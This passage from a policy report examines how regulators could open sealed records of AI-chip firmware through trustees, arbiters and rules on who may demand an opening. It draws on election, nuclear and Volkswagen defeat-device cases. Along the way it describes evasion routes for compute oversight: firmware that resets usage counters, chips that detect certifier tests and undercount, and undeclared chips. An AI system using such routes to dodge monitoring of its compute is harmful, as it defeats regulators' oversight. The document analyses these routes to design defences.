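The dealer who draws the curve knows the secret, so it is better to have no dealer. Each trustee can generate its own key and publish the public part, and the product of the public parts is the joint public key. *REACTIVE*, a study of trustees in electronic elections by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, explains how a dishonest trustee can exploit this by waiting until the others have published K₁ and K₂, picking a key K whose secret it knows, and publishing K / (K₁K₂). The joint key is then K, so that trustee alone can decrypt everything. The usual defence is for each trustee to prove that it knows the secret behind the value it publishes. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published protocol, which the voting system Belenios cites as its basis, is vulnerable to this attack, although Belenios includes an extra proof that prevents it.

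Trustees can also renew their shares without changing the secret by adding shares of a new random curve whose value at x = 0 is 0. An attacker who steals one share this year and two after a renewal next year can't combine the three to recover the secret. This suits a system whose records must stay sealed for years.

The operator can keep the opening values as well. The arbiter would ask the operator first and go to the trustees only if the operator refused or had lost the values. Camenisch and Shoup describe a similar arrangement for signing contracts, in which each side first gives the other a verifiably encrypted signature and a third party acts only if one side backs out. This combination seems the best of those considered here, because the operator would normally know about every opening but couldn't prevent one.

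### When the trustees aren't independent

The figures for three of five trustees assume that trustees fail independently. But if all five are in one country, its government could order them to open records and keep quiet about it, and if they all use one vendor's equipment, they share its flaws. If there were a 2% chance of a single event that compromised all five, the probability of a secret opening would rise from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Adding more trustees with the same exposure wouldn't reduce that 2% risk.

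Benaloh and colleagues show how easily this happens. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens acted as trustees and unlocked their devices with their fingerprints. But the election administrator supplied the devices with the software already installed and kept them in its own safes afterwards. It also stored copies of the keys there on thumb drives in case a device broke, so in effect there was one custodian. Swiss Post runs its part of the Swiss voting system on four different operating systems, which protects against a flaw in any one of them, but the teams running them all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority.

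Trustees for AI chips would probably be better equipped than volunteers in a county election, since they would be institutions with technical staff. Trustees from a court, a standards agency, an auditor, a university and a foreign regulator would have different employers and could buy different equipment. They would still have to understand what they were decrypting. Benaloh and colleagues found that trustees often just press the buttons they are told to press, and a trustee who does that for the regulator provides no independent check.

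In a dispute, trustees may also be unavailable by choice. Suppose the operator and the regulator each appoint two trustees and choose the fifth together, so that neither side alone has the three trustees needed. If the operator's two trustees refuse to take part, the other three must all be available, and the chance of failure rises from 0.86% to 27%. It would be safer if both sides approved every trustee and none represented the operator.

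### The case against key escrow

Key escrow means storing copies of secret keys with someone who will hand them over on lawful demand. In the 1990s, the US government proposed it for encrypted communications, using a device called the Clipper chip, and then abandoned the plan. When officials again asked for access to encrypted data, Abelson and colleagues, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, explained why they thought any such system would be dangerous.

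Their main objection is that a store of keys attracts attackers and gives whoever breaks in the same access as the police. This has already happened with systems built for lawful access. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. Insiders are as dangerous as outsiders, and at Telecom Italia they appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over ten years.

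A store of opening values has the same weakness. When someone publishes a flaw in release B, a list of the chips that run it would be valuable to an attacker.

A sealed commitment contains firmware versions and settings, which are much less sensitive than private messages, and much of this information loses its value once the operator has updated its chips. A thief who stole the trustees' keys would also need the encrypted values from the regulator's files. Even then, the thief couldn't forge anything, because a stolen opening value can't change what a chip has signed. Abelson and colleagues warn that this protection is missing for modern encrypted messages, where handing over the key also lets the recipient fake messages.

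Opening a commitment is also less urgent than police access. Abelson and colleagues accept that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but say this is impractical because police demand rapid access. An arbiter investigating what a chip ran last March can wait several days for three trustees to meet. The system would also be much smaller, with a few manufacturers and large operators, whereas Abelson and colleagues were considering millions of applications and thousands of police agencies.

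These differences only partly answer the objection. Modern messaging systems delete each key after use, so that someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Escrow and sealed commitments can't offer this protection, because their purpose is to let someone read old records. The trustees could limit the damage from a stolen key by creating a new key every quarter and destroying each one after its deadline for disputes had passed. A thief who obtained one quarter's key could then open about 900,000 reports in the example, about half of the six-month file. The keys would still be attractive to a government that wanted to attack an operator's data centres, because even old settings can reveal how a company runs its machines.

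This answer would no longer hold if the contents of the sealed records changed. Once regulators had trustees and a procedure, they might also ask operators to seal hashes of models, training data or customer requests, some of which are far more sensitive than a firmware version. A law establishing the trustees should therefore list the items a record may contain.

Abelson and colleagues suggest that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle, since every government would want the access that one government has. An operator with data centres in three countries could face three regulators, each with its own trustees. Separate keys for the chips in each country would keep a government from opening records from another country. But the operator would probably run the same firmware everywhere, so an opening in one country could reveal much about its chips in the others.

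### A public record of openings

Even an honest arbiter might open more records than the law allows, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. American courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders. Judges often seal these orders and forbid technology companies to tell the people concerned, and many orders that should eventually become public never do because the courts forget about them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes an append-only public log. When a judge issues an order, the judge posts a commitment to its text, along with the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their request and the company posts one to its response, each with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order. The public can see that surveillance took place and can demand the text when the seal expires.

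An arbiter could use such a log for chip records. Before each opening, it would post the date, the number of chips, a commitment to the text of the demand, and the day the text will become public. Each trustee would check for this entry before using its share. An operator could compare the log with the demands it had received, and the public could see how often records were opened. The check would also protect against forged demands. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap going for about a year. A trustee checking a log would have found no entry from the court and refused.

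An opening that nobody records won't appear in the log. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match events, and that a police agency and a company acting together could post nothing. They rely on judges to demand the log entry when the data is offered as evidence. This would work against a regulator that wants to fine an operator, but not against an official who sells firmware histories to a competitor, since the histories would never reach a court.

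Benaloh and colleagues suggest hardware that records its own use. Each trustee's share would sit in a protected device that signs a log of every decryption and finally attests that it has erased the share. The regulator and the operator could compare the signed logs with the public one. Three corrupt trustees could then open a record without leaving a trace only if they also defeated the devices. With some types, they could do this by restoring a device to an earlier state, which can erase a use from its log. Hardware security modules, the specialised devices that banks use for valuable keys, offer better physical protection but are expensive and complicated to operate. A regulator could probably afford them for a handful of trustees.

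## Who may demand an opening, and on what grounds?

Trustees can refuse an improper demand only if rules define a proper one. No published design appears to set such rules for chip measurements, so they have to come from reasoning and from fields that already handle sealed evidence, above all nuclear arms control. A sensible start is to have one party request the opening, a second decide whether the reason is good enough, and a third, the arbiter, see the measurement and report the answer.

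### Possible requesters

The market regulator in the running example has the best reason to demand an opening, because it compares usage totals with the operator's declarations. It also holds the commitments. If it could approve its own demands, the commitments would hide nothing from it and would protect the operator no better than plain hashes.

An export-control agency that licenses chip sales to other countries may want to know whether an exported chip still runs the firmware its licence required, such as a release that reports the chip's location. The agency can punish a refusal to open the commitment by blocking the next shipment, even if its inspectors can't enter the building. But trustees in the operator's country may not be accountable to the agency.

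A court is slow, but it hears both sides and can order people who never signed anything to cooperate. Judges are unlikely to compare hashes themselves, so a court would probably appoint an expert, who would see the measurements under a duty of confidentiality and report only whether a chip ran release B.

A company that rents accelerators has a legitimate interest only in the machines it rented, for the hours it rented them. If it suspects that its provider ran vulnerable firmware, it could go to a commercial arbitrator, a private judge whom both companies accepted in their contract. The arbitrator's authority comes from that contract, so the trustees would have to agree in advance to follow such decisions.

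A treaty inspectorate acts for several governments and usually has no court to enforce its demands. A state complies because it agreed to, and it can stop complying. It may also suspect the inspectors of collecting targets for an attack, so a treaty would have to define each permitted demand more narrowly than a national law would.

### Five grounds

| Ground | What the requester must show | Who decides | Smallest useful opening |
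|---|---|---|---|
| Newly found flaw | A repeatable test in which a named release breaks the certified property | An independent official, under a rule fixed in advance | Whether each chip ran that release, and when |
| Failed property check | The invalid or missing report | Nobody, since the failure itself triggers the opening | Firmware and settings in the last good record and the next one |
| Incident | What happened, when, and which chips could have played a part | A court or independent official | The components that could have caused it, on those chips and dates |
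| Credible tip | Details that someone other than the informant has confirmed | A judge, in private if a hearing would expose the informant | The few records that the tip concerns |
| Random selection | A draw that followed the agreed procedure | The draw | One component on each chip drawn |

A newly found flaw is the easiest ground to judge because nobody accuses the operator of anything. For release B, the regulator would give the official the test that resets the usage counter. The hosts would then prove, where they can, that their old commitments don't contain B, and only the remaining commitments would need opening. If 2,500 chips ran B at some point, the regulator would get their chip numbers with dates, but would not learn which of the other 7,500 ran A and which ran C.

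A failed check often has an innocent cause, such as a memory repair. Comparing the records from before and after the repair would show that the firmware stayed the same.

Tips are easier to abuse, since a competitor can send one anonymously. Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern. A similar panel could screen tips about chips before a judge sees them.

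### What random openings can catch

Random openings require no suspicion. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips, or 1%, ran forbidden firmware, and the arbiter opens the records of 300 chips drawn at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing those 100 chips, so the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the arbiter has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Spread over a year, the 300 openings come to about six a week.

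The method is much weaker against an operator that cheats on a handful of chips:

| Chips with forbidden firmware | Chance that 300 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

An operator who cheats only briefly is also harder to catch. If the 100 chips ran the forbidden firmware for one week in six months, 700 of the 1.8 million daily reports would show it, and 300 reports drawn at random would have an 11% chance of including one of them. Drawing 300 chips instead, and opening the commitments for all their start-ups over the six months, brings the chance back to 95%. If each chip started once a week, that would take 7,800 openings instead of 300.

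The daily property check should already reject forbidden firmware, so random openings mainly test the check itself. Someone who stole the certifier's key, for example, could certify any firmware, and every daily report would look normal. An opening would reveal a measurement that the certifier had never approved.

Neither side should choose the chips. The regulator can pick a number from 0 to 9,999 and file a commitment to it, after which the operator announces its own number. If the numbers are 6,413 and 8,250, their sum is 14,663 and the remainder after dividing by 10,000 is 4,663, so that chip is selected. The operator chooses without knowing the regulator's number, which the regulator can no longer change. The regulator could still abandon a draw if it disliked the result, so the rules should require it to reveal its number every time.

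### The nuclear escrow

Philippe and colleagues worked out who may ask for what, and when, for the nuclear declaration that the United States wants from North Korea.

Their escrow uses a grid that covers the country from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. This gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, about 1.15 miles apart from north to south and 0.89 miles from east to west. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, and the point's two grid numbers, written in binary, give the path from the root to that leaf. For example, point (420, 360) has the path 110100100 followed by 101101000. Anyone can therefore work out which leaf belongs to which place.

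Only 100 to 200 of the tree's leaves would describe real sites. The rest would be commitments to nothing, which look the same from outside. North Korea would publish only the root, which is short enough for its diplomats to bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

The entry for a site has two layers. The outer layer contains a random number from North Korea, a random number from the inspectors, the site's type, location and status, and the hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, the missiles, and the amounts and composition of the uranium and plutonium. The inspectors' number works like the regulator's nonce and stops North Korea from reusing an old file. The two layers would let North Korea disclose in one month that a storage site exists and wait until just before inspectors arrive to disclose what it contains.

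In the scenario Philippe and colleagues describe, North Korea first agrees to freeze production and not to move weapons between sites. It then opens one site at a time, and inspectors visit, compare the contents with the entry and tag the items. Each match makes the unopened part more believable. Confidence would grow faster if the inspectors chose sites at random, but the researchers expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites that are already known.

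The United States can also ask about a place that North Korea hasn't opened. If it believes it has detected banned activity there, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea has to prove whether the declaration includes that point. If the point is included, both sides wait for a later inspection. If it isn't, a special inspection has to show that nothing prohibited is happening there. North Korea can't know in advance which coordinates the United States will name, so leaving a site out is risky, and Philippe and colleagues conclude that a complete declaration would be in its interest.

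This challenge requires very little disclosure from either side. The United States names a site without explaining how it found it, and North Korea reveals nothing about other sites. A treaty would probably still have to limit the number of challenges, because a rival could otherwise name every suspicious valley on its satellite images and get a confirmed target from each positive answer.

### Warhead passports

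*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system designed for the United States and Russia in which every warhead has a "passport" with a new entry for each move, repair or other event. The owner sends the other country a commitment to each entry, with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry obeys the treaty's rules. At agreed intervals, each country picks some of the other's commitments and names the fields it wants to see, such as the location and the operation. The owner opens only those fields.

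Even a narrow opening can reveal more than the fields it covers. If the United States discloses that it maintained a warhead in Pantex, Texas, and opens the link to the previous entry, Russia learns that the previous entry has the same location, because only a transport entry could have changed it.

Opening one report from a chip can also reveal what the chip measured in other reports, because chips take their measurements at start-up and each report shows the boot counter in plain text. If the counter reads 212 in every report from 1 to 30 March, opening one report reveals the firmware for all thirty days. Whoever approves an opening should therefore count the number of start-ups it reveals rather than the number of reports.

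Perry also plans for honest failures. In one example, the treaty allows 72 to 80 hours for moving a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't prove that the trip obeyed the rule, so it marks the entry as an exception, opens the fields containing the exception and the explanation, and proves that they belong to the commitment. The United States accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission. The two countries agree on the challenge schedule and penalties before the first exchange. A chip operator could likewise report a repair on the day it happens, which would be more convincing than explaining it after a demand.

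The prototype takes about 37 minutes on a rented server to produce each proof, although checking one takes less than 25 milliseconds. Producing a daily proof for each of 10,000 chips would occupy about 260 servers. Much of the work comes from computing both an American and a Russian hash function inside the proof, and Perry estimates that a hash function designed for such proofs would cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold.

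### Chips that never committed

Philippe and colleagues' system allows questions about any place in North Korea because its grid covers the whole country. Perry's system has no comparable grid or list and hides even the number of warheads, so a country that left one out of the first exchange would never have to explain the omission. Perry expects on-site inspections and other monitoring to supplement the system.

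A chip that never made a commitment has nothing to open. It might be a smuggled chip, an older model without the function, or one that an operator runs in an undeclared building. The arbiter will never find this chip's records in a random draw, no matter how many records it draws.

The manufacturer's delivery records could serve the same purpose as the grid. Suppose NVIDIA has delivered 10,050 accelerators to the operator and the regulator receives reports from 10,000. Without opening any commitments, the regulator can see that 50 are missing, and the operator has to say where they are. An inspector can check a claim that they are in a storeroom, and if the operator sold them, the buyer should be filing reports. This works only if the manufacturer lists its deliveries honestly and every resale is recorded, and smugglers exploit resales.

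Chips on the list also stop reporting for ordinary reasons, and a chip without power can't sign a statement that it is off. The operator would have to sign one, for example that chip 4,663 was off from 3 to 9 March. When the chip is back on, its boot counter can be used to check the statement. If the counter read 41 before the break and 42 after it, the statement is plausible, but if it reads 44, the chip started twice in between. A chip that never comes back on can't be checked this way and needs a physical inspection.

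### What the law requires at present

Three recent laws or bills come closest to these powers, and none of them appears to require anyone to keep chip measurements.

The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill, concerns where chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism can use software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an operator could move incriminating equipment before a "periodic" audit, and says inspections therefore have to be random or at very short notice. Sealed records depend less on surprise, because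 the operator can't change a commitment already on file.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to its inclusion in the final text. Congress had not yet passed that text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

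An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That same week, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can show US government auditors where the chips are. A manufacturer can evidently impose reporting on its customers before a law requires it, and it could do the same with sealed commitments. There is also a technical reason to want them, because a location reported by firmware is only as reliable as the firmware. The Commerce Department could ask for measurements for that reason, but the passages that Rehman quotes don't require it to.

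The second text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is already in force. With it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, closed a gap in its chip rules in November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The duty can also arise after the sale, if a data centre later takes on such customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

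The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An H100 is rated at roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A certified usage counter could help a data centre show how much computing it had sold to whom, but the rule relies on paperwork. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. These records would not show what firmware a chip had loaded.

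Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the national authorities that supervise products see the source code of a high-risk AI system only if they give reasons and meet two conditions. They must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and they must already have tried testing and auditing with the provider's own data and documents, or found these insufficient. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, including their source code.

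These powers concern AI systems and models, so an authority would probably struggle to use them to demand a chip's firmware history. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but those logs record what the AI system did. The two conditions in Article 74(13) would still make a good test for demands prompted by incidents and tips. The requester would have to show that it needs the measurement to settle a particular question, and that property reports, zero-knowledge proofs and the operator's documents have not settled it.

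### Refusals, lost values and appeals

Lawyers disagree about how the Commerce rule treats a data centre that can't or won't provide information about its customers. Holland & Knight reads the law as presuming that the supplier knows about the prohibited use, which triggers the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead calls the refusal a warning sign, and The National Law Review describes a "red flag" that the supplier has to resolve before going ahead. The supplier could presumably resolve it by finding other evidence, so this reading is easier on an honest company whose customer is merely uncooperative.

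Courts call the harsher approach an adverse inference. If a party withholds evidence, the court may assume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. For release B, the regulator could assume that a chip with an unopened record ran B at full speed throughout and that its counter is unreliable. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could do about 1.6 × 10^22 in six months. An operator that refused to open the records of 100 chips would be assumed to have performed about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the strict threshold of 10^24 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If an operator lost the records of three chips in a disk failure, the same assumption would add less than 5% of that threshold to its total.

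The assumption therefore places little burden on an honest operator and removes most of the benefit of destroying evidence. It suits licences and civil penalties better than criminal trials, where many countries limit what a court may conclude from a defendant's silence.

It should also be hard for an operator to claim that it lost only certain opening values. In Perry's system, each country derives all its random numbers from one long-term secret key. An operator that did this could not plausibly lose only March's opening values, because the same key produces April's. The operator doesn't need to have kept the measurement either, since the opening value is usually enough to find it. The weakness is that a thief who steals the key can derive every opening value.

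The opposite abuse is a fishing request, which asks for many records in the hope that one will be embarrassing. Limiting the size of each request isn't enough, because ten small requests can together reveal a complete firmware history. The official who approves openings should keep a running total of the start-up records opened for each operator, and a requester that wants to exceed an agreed annual number should have to go to court. Requests about newly found flaws could be exempt from the limit if the arbiter reports only which chips ran the flawed release.

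Appeals have to come before the opening, because nobody can make the arbiter forget a measurement. Giving notice of an ordinary search is risky, since the suspect may shred the files. Here, the operator can safely have two weeks to object if trustees hold encrypted opening values, because it cannot tamper with the evidence. If the operator alone holds the values, it could delete them in that time, although the adverse inference would then apply. An appeal should also pause any planned destruction of the trustees' old keys, or an operator could win by delaying.

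### Fault or malice

An opened record may match no approved release, or the hash may fail to match the commitment. A failed hash doesn't show whether the operator tampered with something or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the threat of discovery loses its force. If the regulator treats every malfunction as a violation, operators will soon stop cooperating. The low-trust architecture for rival states therefore calls for an agreed series of steps that ends in one finding or the other, but leaves the details to the parties. For chips, the steps could be these:

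1. The arbiter and the operator each recompute the hash from the same data, which catches formatting errors and mixed-up records.
2. The operator explains the mismatch by a deadline, and the manufacturer confirms what it can, such as a memory repair.
3. The arbiter opens the records immediately before and after the disputed one, and the other components of the same chip.
4. An independent laboratory loads an approved release on the chip and checks whether the chip commits to the right hash.
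5. The official or court rules that the cause was a fault or a deliberate act.

The parties need to know how often honest chips fail, which they can measure by testing before the system starts. If one honest report in 100,000 fails, the 1.8 million reports in the example should include about 18 failures. Sixty failures would be very hard to attribute to chance, and even 18 would be suspicious if they all came from the same few machines.

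Some chips will have burned out before the laboratory sees them, so the rules need a default for cases that nobody can resolve. The rules could treat unexplained mismatches as faults up to the expected number, while counting each chip as fully used, and treat any excess as deliberate. A national regulator can enforce such a default through the courts. Between rival states, a joint commission can examine the evidence but can't compel either government to accept a finding of malice, so each would decide for itself whether to stay in the agreement.

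## Does opening a commitment give investigators back what they lost?

A regulator that receives exact measurements can search the firmware history of every chip at any time. With property reports alone it has no such history, and with commitments it has a sealed one and can read only the parts an arbiter opens. The table compares the three arrangements on five tasks from the running example, in which 10,000 chips ran releases A, B and C, and release B let the operator reset the usage counter.

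| Task | Exact measurements | Properties only | Properties and commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what one chip had loaded on one date | Yes, by looking it up | No, only that it was an approved release | Yes, if the opening succeeds |
| Find every chip that ran release B | Yes, with one search | No, unless the operator's own records are honest | Mostly, with proofs about sealed records and some openings |
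| Explain how a certified property turned out false | Yes, if somebody kept the firmware | Only by examining every certified release | Yes, if the opening succeeds and somebody kept the firmware |
| Notice a pattern that nobody thought to ask about | Yes | Hardly ever | Hardly ever while the records stay closed |
| Prove the finding to a court | Yes | Only which property the chip claimed | Yes, with one more step for experts to explain |

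### One chip or ten thousand

To find out what chip 4,663 had loaded on 12 March, the arbiter opens the record of the chip's last start-up before that date. The answer is as reliable as an open report, because the same root of trust takes the same measurement either way. Getting it takes days instead of seconds, because an official has to approve the demand and trustees have to decrypt the values. If the regulator had only the properties, or if the opening value no longer existed, it would have to ask the operator which of the three releases the chip was running.

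Finding every chip that ran release B takes more work. If each chip starts once a week, the fleet files 260,000 start-up records in six months. For each record, the operator's software can prove that the hidden measurement isn't release B, and all the proofs together take up less than 400 megabytes. The arbiter then opens only the records whose proof fails or never arrives. This requires Pedersen commitments and an operator that kept its opening values. With salted hashes, the proofs take far more computing. Opening all 260,000 records would avoid the need for proofs, but it would give the arbiter the complete firmware history that the operator wanted to protect.

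Even a perfect search finds only the chips whose counters the operator could have reset. A regulator would still have to determine whether the operator did reset them, even if it had the exact measurements.

### From an opened hash to the behaviour of the code

Suppose that nobody knows about the flaw yet. On 12 March, network taps recorded heavy traffic from chip 4,663, but its usage counter barely moved. An investigation could go as follows:

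1. A judge approves an opening, three trustees decrypt the record, and the arbiter recomputes the hash and finds that it matches the commitment on file.
2. The arbiter looks up the opened measurement in the manufacturer's list of reference values and finds release B.
3. Investigators fetch the image of release B, the complete file of firmware, from an archive. They hash it themselves to make sure that they have what the chip measured.
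4. They read the code that runs the counter and find a maintenance command that sets it to zero without leaving a trace.
5. They load release B on a spare chip, run a known amount of work, send the command and watch the counter return to zero.
6. They read the certifier's files and learn that the certifier tested whether the counter counted, but not whether anything could reset it.

With properties alone, investigators could read all three releases instead of opening the commitment. They might well find the command, but they couldn't show that chip 4,663 had been running the release that contained it.

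Every step after the second depends on an archive. A list of reference values can't serve as one, because nobody can recover a file from its hash, and manufacturers may stop distributing old releases. Requiring the certifier to deposit the image, the permitted settings and the documentation before signing a property certificate would solve most of this, because every valid property report would then correspond to an archived image. Even at a gigabyte each, 300 releases would fit on one ordinary disk.

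The archive should also hold source code, which is much easier to read than machine code. Investigators then need to confirm that the image was built from that source. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to exactly the same file, they can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with the opened measurement. Otherwise they could use a signed build report, as in Imamura's design.

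Some opened hashes will match no known release. The arbiter first has to rule out a repair or a recording error. If neither explains the hash, the chip probably ran a test build, a version made for one customer, or firmware signed without permission. The manufacturer's signing records should contain the missing file. If they don't, investigators have to guess at possible versions and compare their hashes. For example, they could rebuild release B with all 1,024 combinations of ten optional patches, but this fails if the operator's version isn't among them.

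An unknown hash is still useful evidence if the chip had a valid property report, because it means either the certifier's records are incomplete or another party has the certifier's signing key.

### Cars and slot machines that identify their software

Some regulators already collect exact software identifiers. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*, California reads two values from a car's engine computer during the Smog Check, its mandatory regular emissions inspection. The calibration identification, or Cal ID, is the manufacturer's name for the program. The computer calculates the calibration verification number, or CVN, from the program itself, so any change to the program produces a different number. The Cal ID roughly corresponds to a firmware version, and the CVN to a measurement.

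Since 19 July 2021, a car has failed the inspection if its software comes from neither the manufacturer nor a supplier approved by the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator. The inspector doesn't have to show that the software increases pollution (Autoblog, 2021). Owners who dispute the result go to a referee (Bureau of Automotive Repair, *BAR OIS Modified Software*).

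The engine computer reports the number without a signature from a separate root of trust, which attestation provides, so a skilled tuner could presumably write software that reports the original number.

Gambling regulators typically work similarly. A laboratory tests a slot machine's program and records its signature, which in this industry means a hash or checksum. An inspector can later read the signature from a casino machine and compare it with the approved one. After a disputed jackpot, the comparison shows whether the machine was running the program the laboratory tested.

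Both kinds of regulator can see the identifier, and a casino has little reason to hide from the authorities which approved game it runs. But a regulator's own staff can abuse their access, which is one of the better reasons for sealing information. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, who examined game software for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used what he knew to rig slot machines so that they paid out after a particular sequence of coins.

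### The fraud in Volkswagen's approved code

California's check can catch an owner who has modified a car's software, but not a manufacturer that ships software designed to cheat. A Volkswagen diesel running its factory software has the expected identifier. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", which cut pollution during official tests and let some cars emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

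*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how the device worked. Inspectors test a car on rollers while a driver follows a speed profile, which is public so that anyone can repeat the test. The profile determines how far the car should have travelled after each second. Volkswagen's engine computers stored upper and lower limits on that distance for several tests. They started in the clean mode and stayed in it while the distance was within the limits of at least one test. Once the distance was outside the limits of every test, the software could switch to the settings for normal driving. The documentation called this the "acoustic condition".

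In some Passat firmware from December 2014, three of the ten profiles also ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, which nobody needs to do on rollers. California had already begun to investigate Volkswagen by then.

Contag and colleagues obtained most of their firmware from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and the rest from enthusiasts who modify engines. They also found technical documentation, apparently from Bosch, which made the engine computers. They used the firmware and documentation to build CurveDiff, a program that looks for places where the code reads two curves at the same time point and checks whether the distance driven lies between them. It then compares the curves with published test cycles. CurveDiff averaged less than two minutes per firmware image. It successfully analysed 924 of 963 images and found a potential defeat device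 in 406, of which 333 had at least one active profile.

In the other 73 images, the detection code was present but the settings disabled every profile. The same program can therefore cheat or not, depending on its settings. Bosch wrote the code and the car makers adjusted its constants, so measuring only Bosch's code could not have distinguished the two cases.

Felix Domke, one of the researchers, confirmed the finding on the road. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes finding the function in his own Volkswagen Sharan's software, then recording data while driving the car through the test cycle. This corresponds to loading release B on a spare chip and watching the counter.

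A chipmaker could similarly write firmware that counts correctly when it detects the certifier's standard workload and undercounts at other times. The certificate would be genuine, and every opened commitment would contain an approved measurement. Exact measurements would not help an investigator until somebody suspected the approved firmware and read it.

Sealed measurements would have helped in the Volkswagen work. The researchers couldn't be absolutely certain that their documents were authentic. A tuning site sold them the firmware of a Fiat 500X as an unmodified original, and they could support that claim only by comparing their findings with the German regulator's tests. To learn which models used which image, they relied on spare-parts websites, which don't guarantee that their listings are accurate. With a signed commitment from each car, they could have hashed an image and matched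 it to an opened record to learn which car had run it.

The code was difficult to read even with the files in hand. The engine computers copied part of their program into faster memory at start-up, and the researchers had to reconstruct this copying to avoid missing parts of the code. An archive for AI chips should therefore include a description of how a release unpacks itself and the exact rule the chip uses to measure it.

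CurveDiff looks for test curves in firmware, so it would miss a simpler device that the researchers found by hand in the Fiat, whose code contains none. Under the "homologation" rules, meaning those for official approval, one way for the car to start cleaning its nitrogen oxide filter was available only during the first 1,600 seconds of running, or about 27 minutes. But an archive lets investigators run new searches on old firmware. At CurveDiff's average speed, scanning 300 releases would take about nine hours.

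### Patterns that nobody asked about

Suppose 40 of the 10,000 chips switch from release C to release B every Friday evening and back on Monday morning. A regulator with exact measurements could plot the releases by day and see the switches, even if it suspected nothing beforehand. The pattern might lead it to the reset command before anyone published the flaw.

With properties only, the regulator can't see the pattern at all. With commitments, it still can't see the releases, but it sees the start-up times and boot counters, which the chips report in plain text. Forty chips that restart twice every weekend might look strange enough to justify an opening. If the operator restarted the whole fleet for maintenance at the same times, the forty would not stand out.

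Opening commitments at random doesn't help much with this. A sample of 300 chips would include one or two of the forty on average, and the chance of drawing three or more is about 12%. One odd record would probably look like an isolated case.

According to Ford Muscle's *According to BAR You Can Still Tune a Vehicle in California*, the state inspected about a million cars a month in 2021 and expected to find illegal software in five to ten a day, or roughly one car in 3,300 to 6,700. A random sample of 300 would have at most a 9% chance of finding one. Inspectors read the identifier from every car, so finding these cars doesn't depend on which ones are sampled.

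The state goes further with some vehicles. Under Title 13, § 2196.3, of the California Code of Regulations, the problems a compliance test can find include data that don't fit the profile for the same make or model year. The state builds the profile from all valid test records submitted to it. A regulator with sealed records can't build such a profile from their contents, because it can't learn from them what is normal.

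Other data can sometimes point to a suspicious record. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *BAR Implements Updated Diesel Smog Check Standards* reports that some diesels with illegally modified software passed earlier inspections but failed under stricter rules about the car's self-diagnosis. For AI chips, odd power consumption could justify opening a commitment, as could a mismatch between network traffic and the usage counter.

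Investigators might recover more by using the isolated evaluation environment from the low-trust architecture. An agreed program could search all the sealed records there for rare firmware releases, chips that switched firmware at the same time, or chips that differ from their neighbours, and reveal only which chips looked suspicious. The regulator could then find patterns it hadn't thought of, as long as the program allowed for patterns of that general kind. But it couldn't follow a hunch without first persuading the operator to accept another program. No one appears to have built this for firmware records.

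### Changes after loading, and chips that measure falsely

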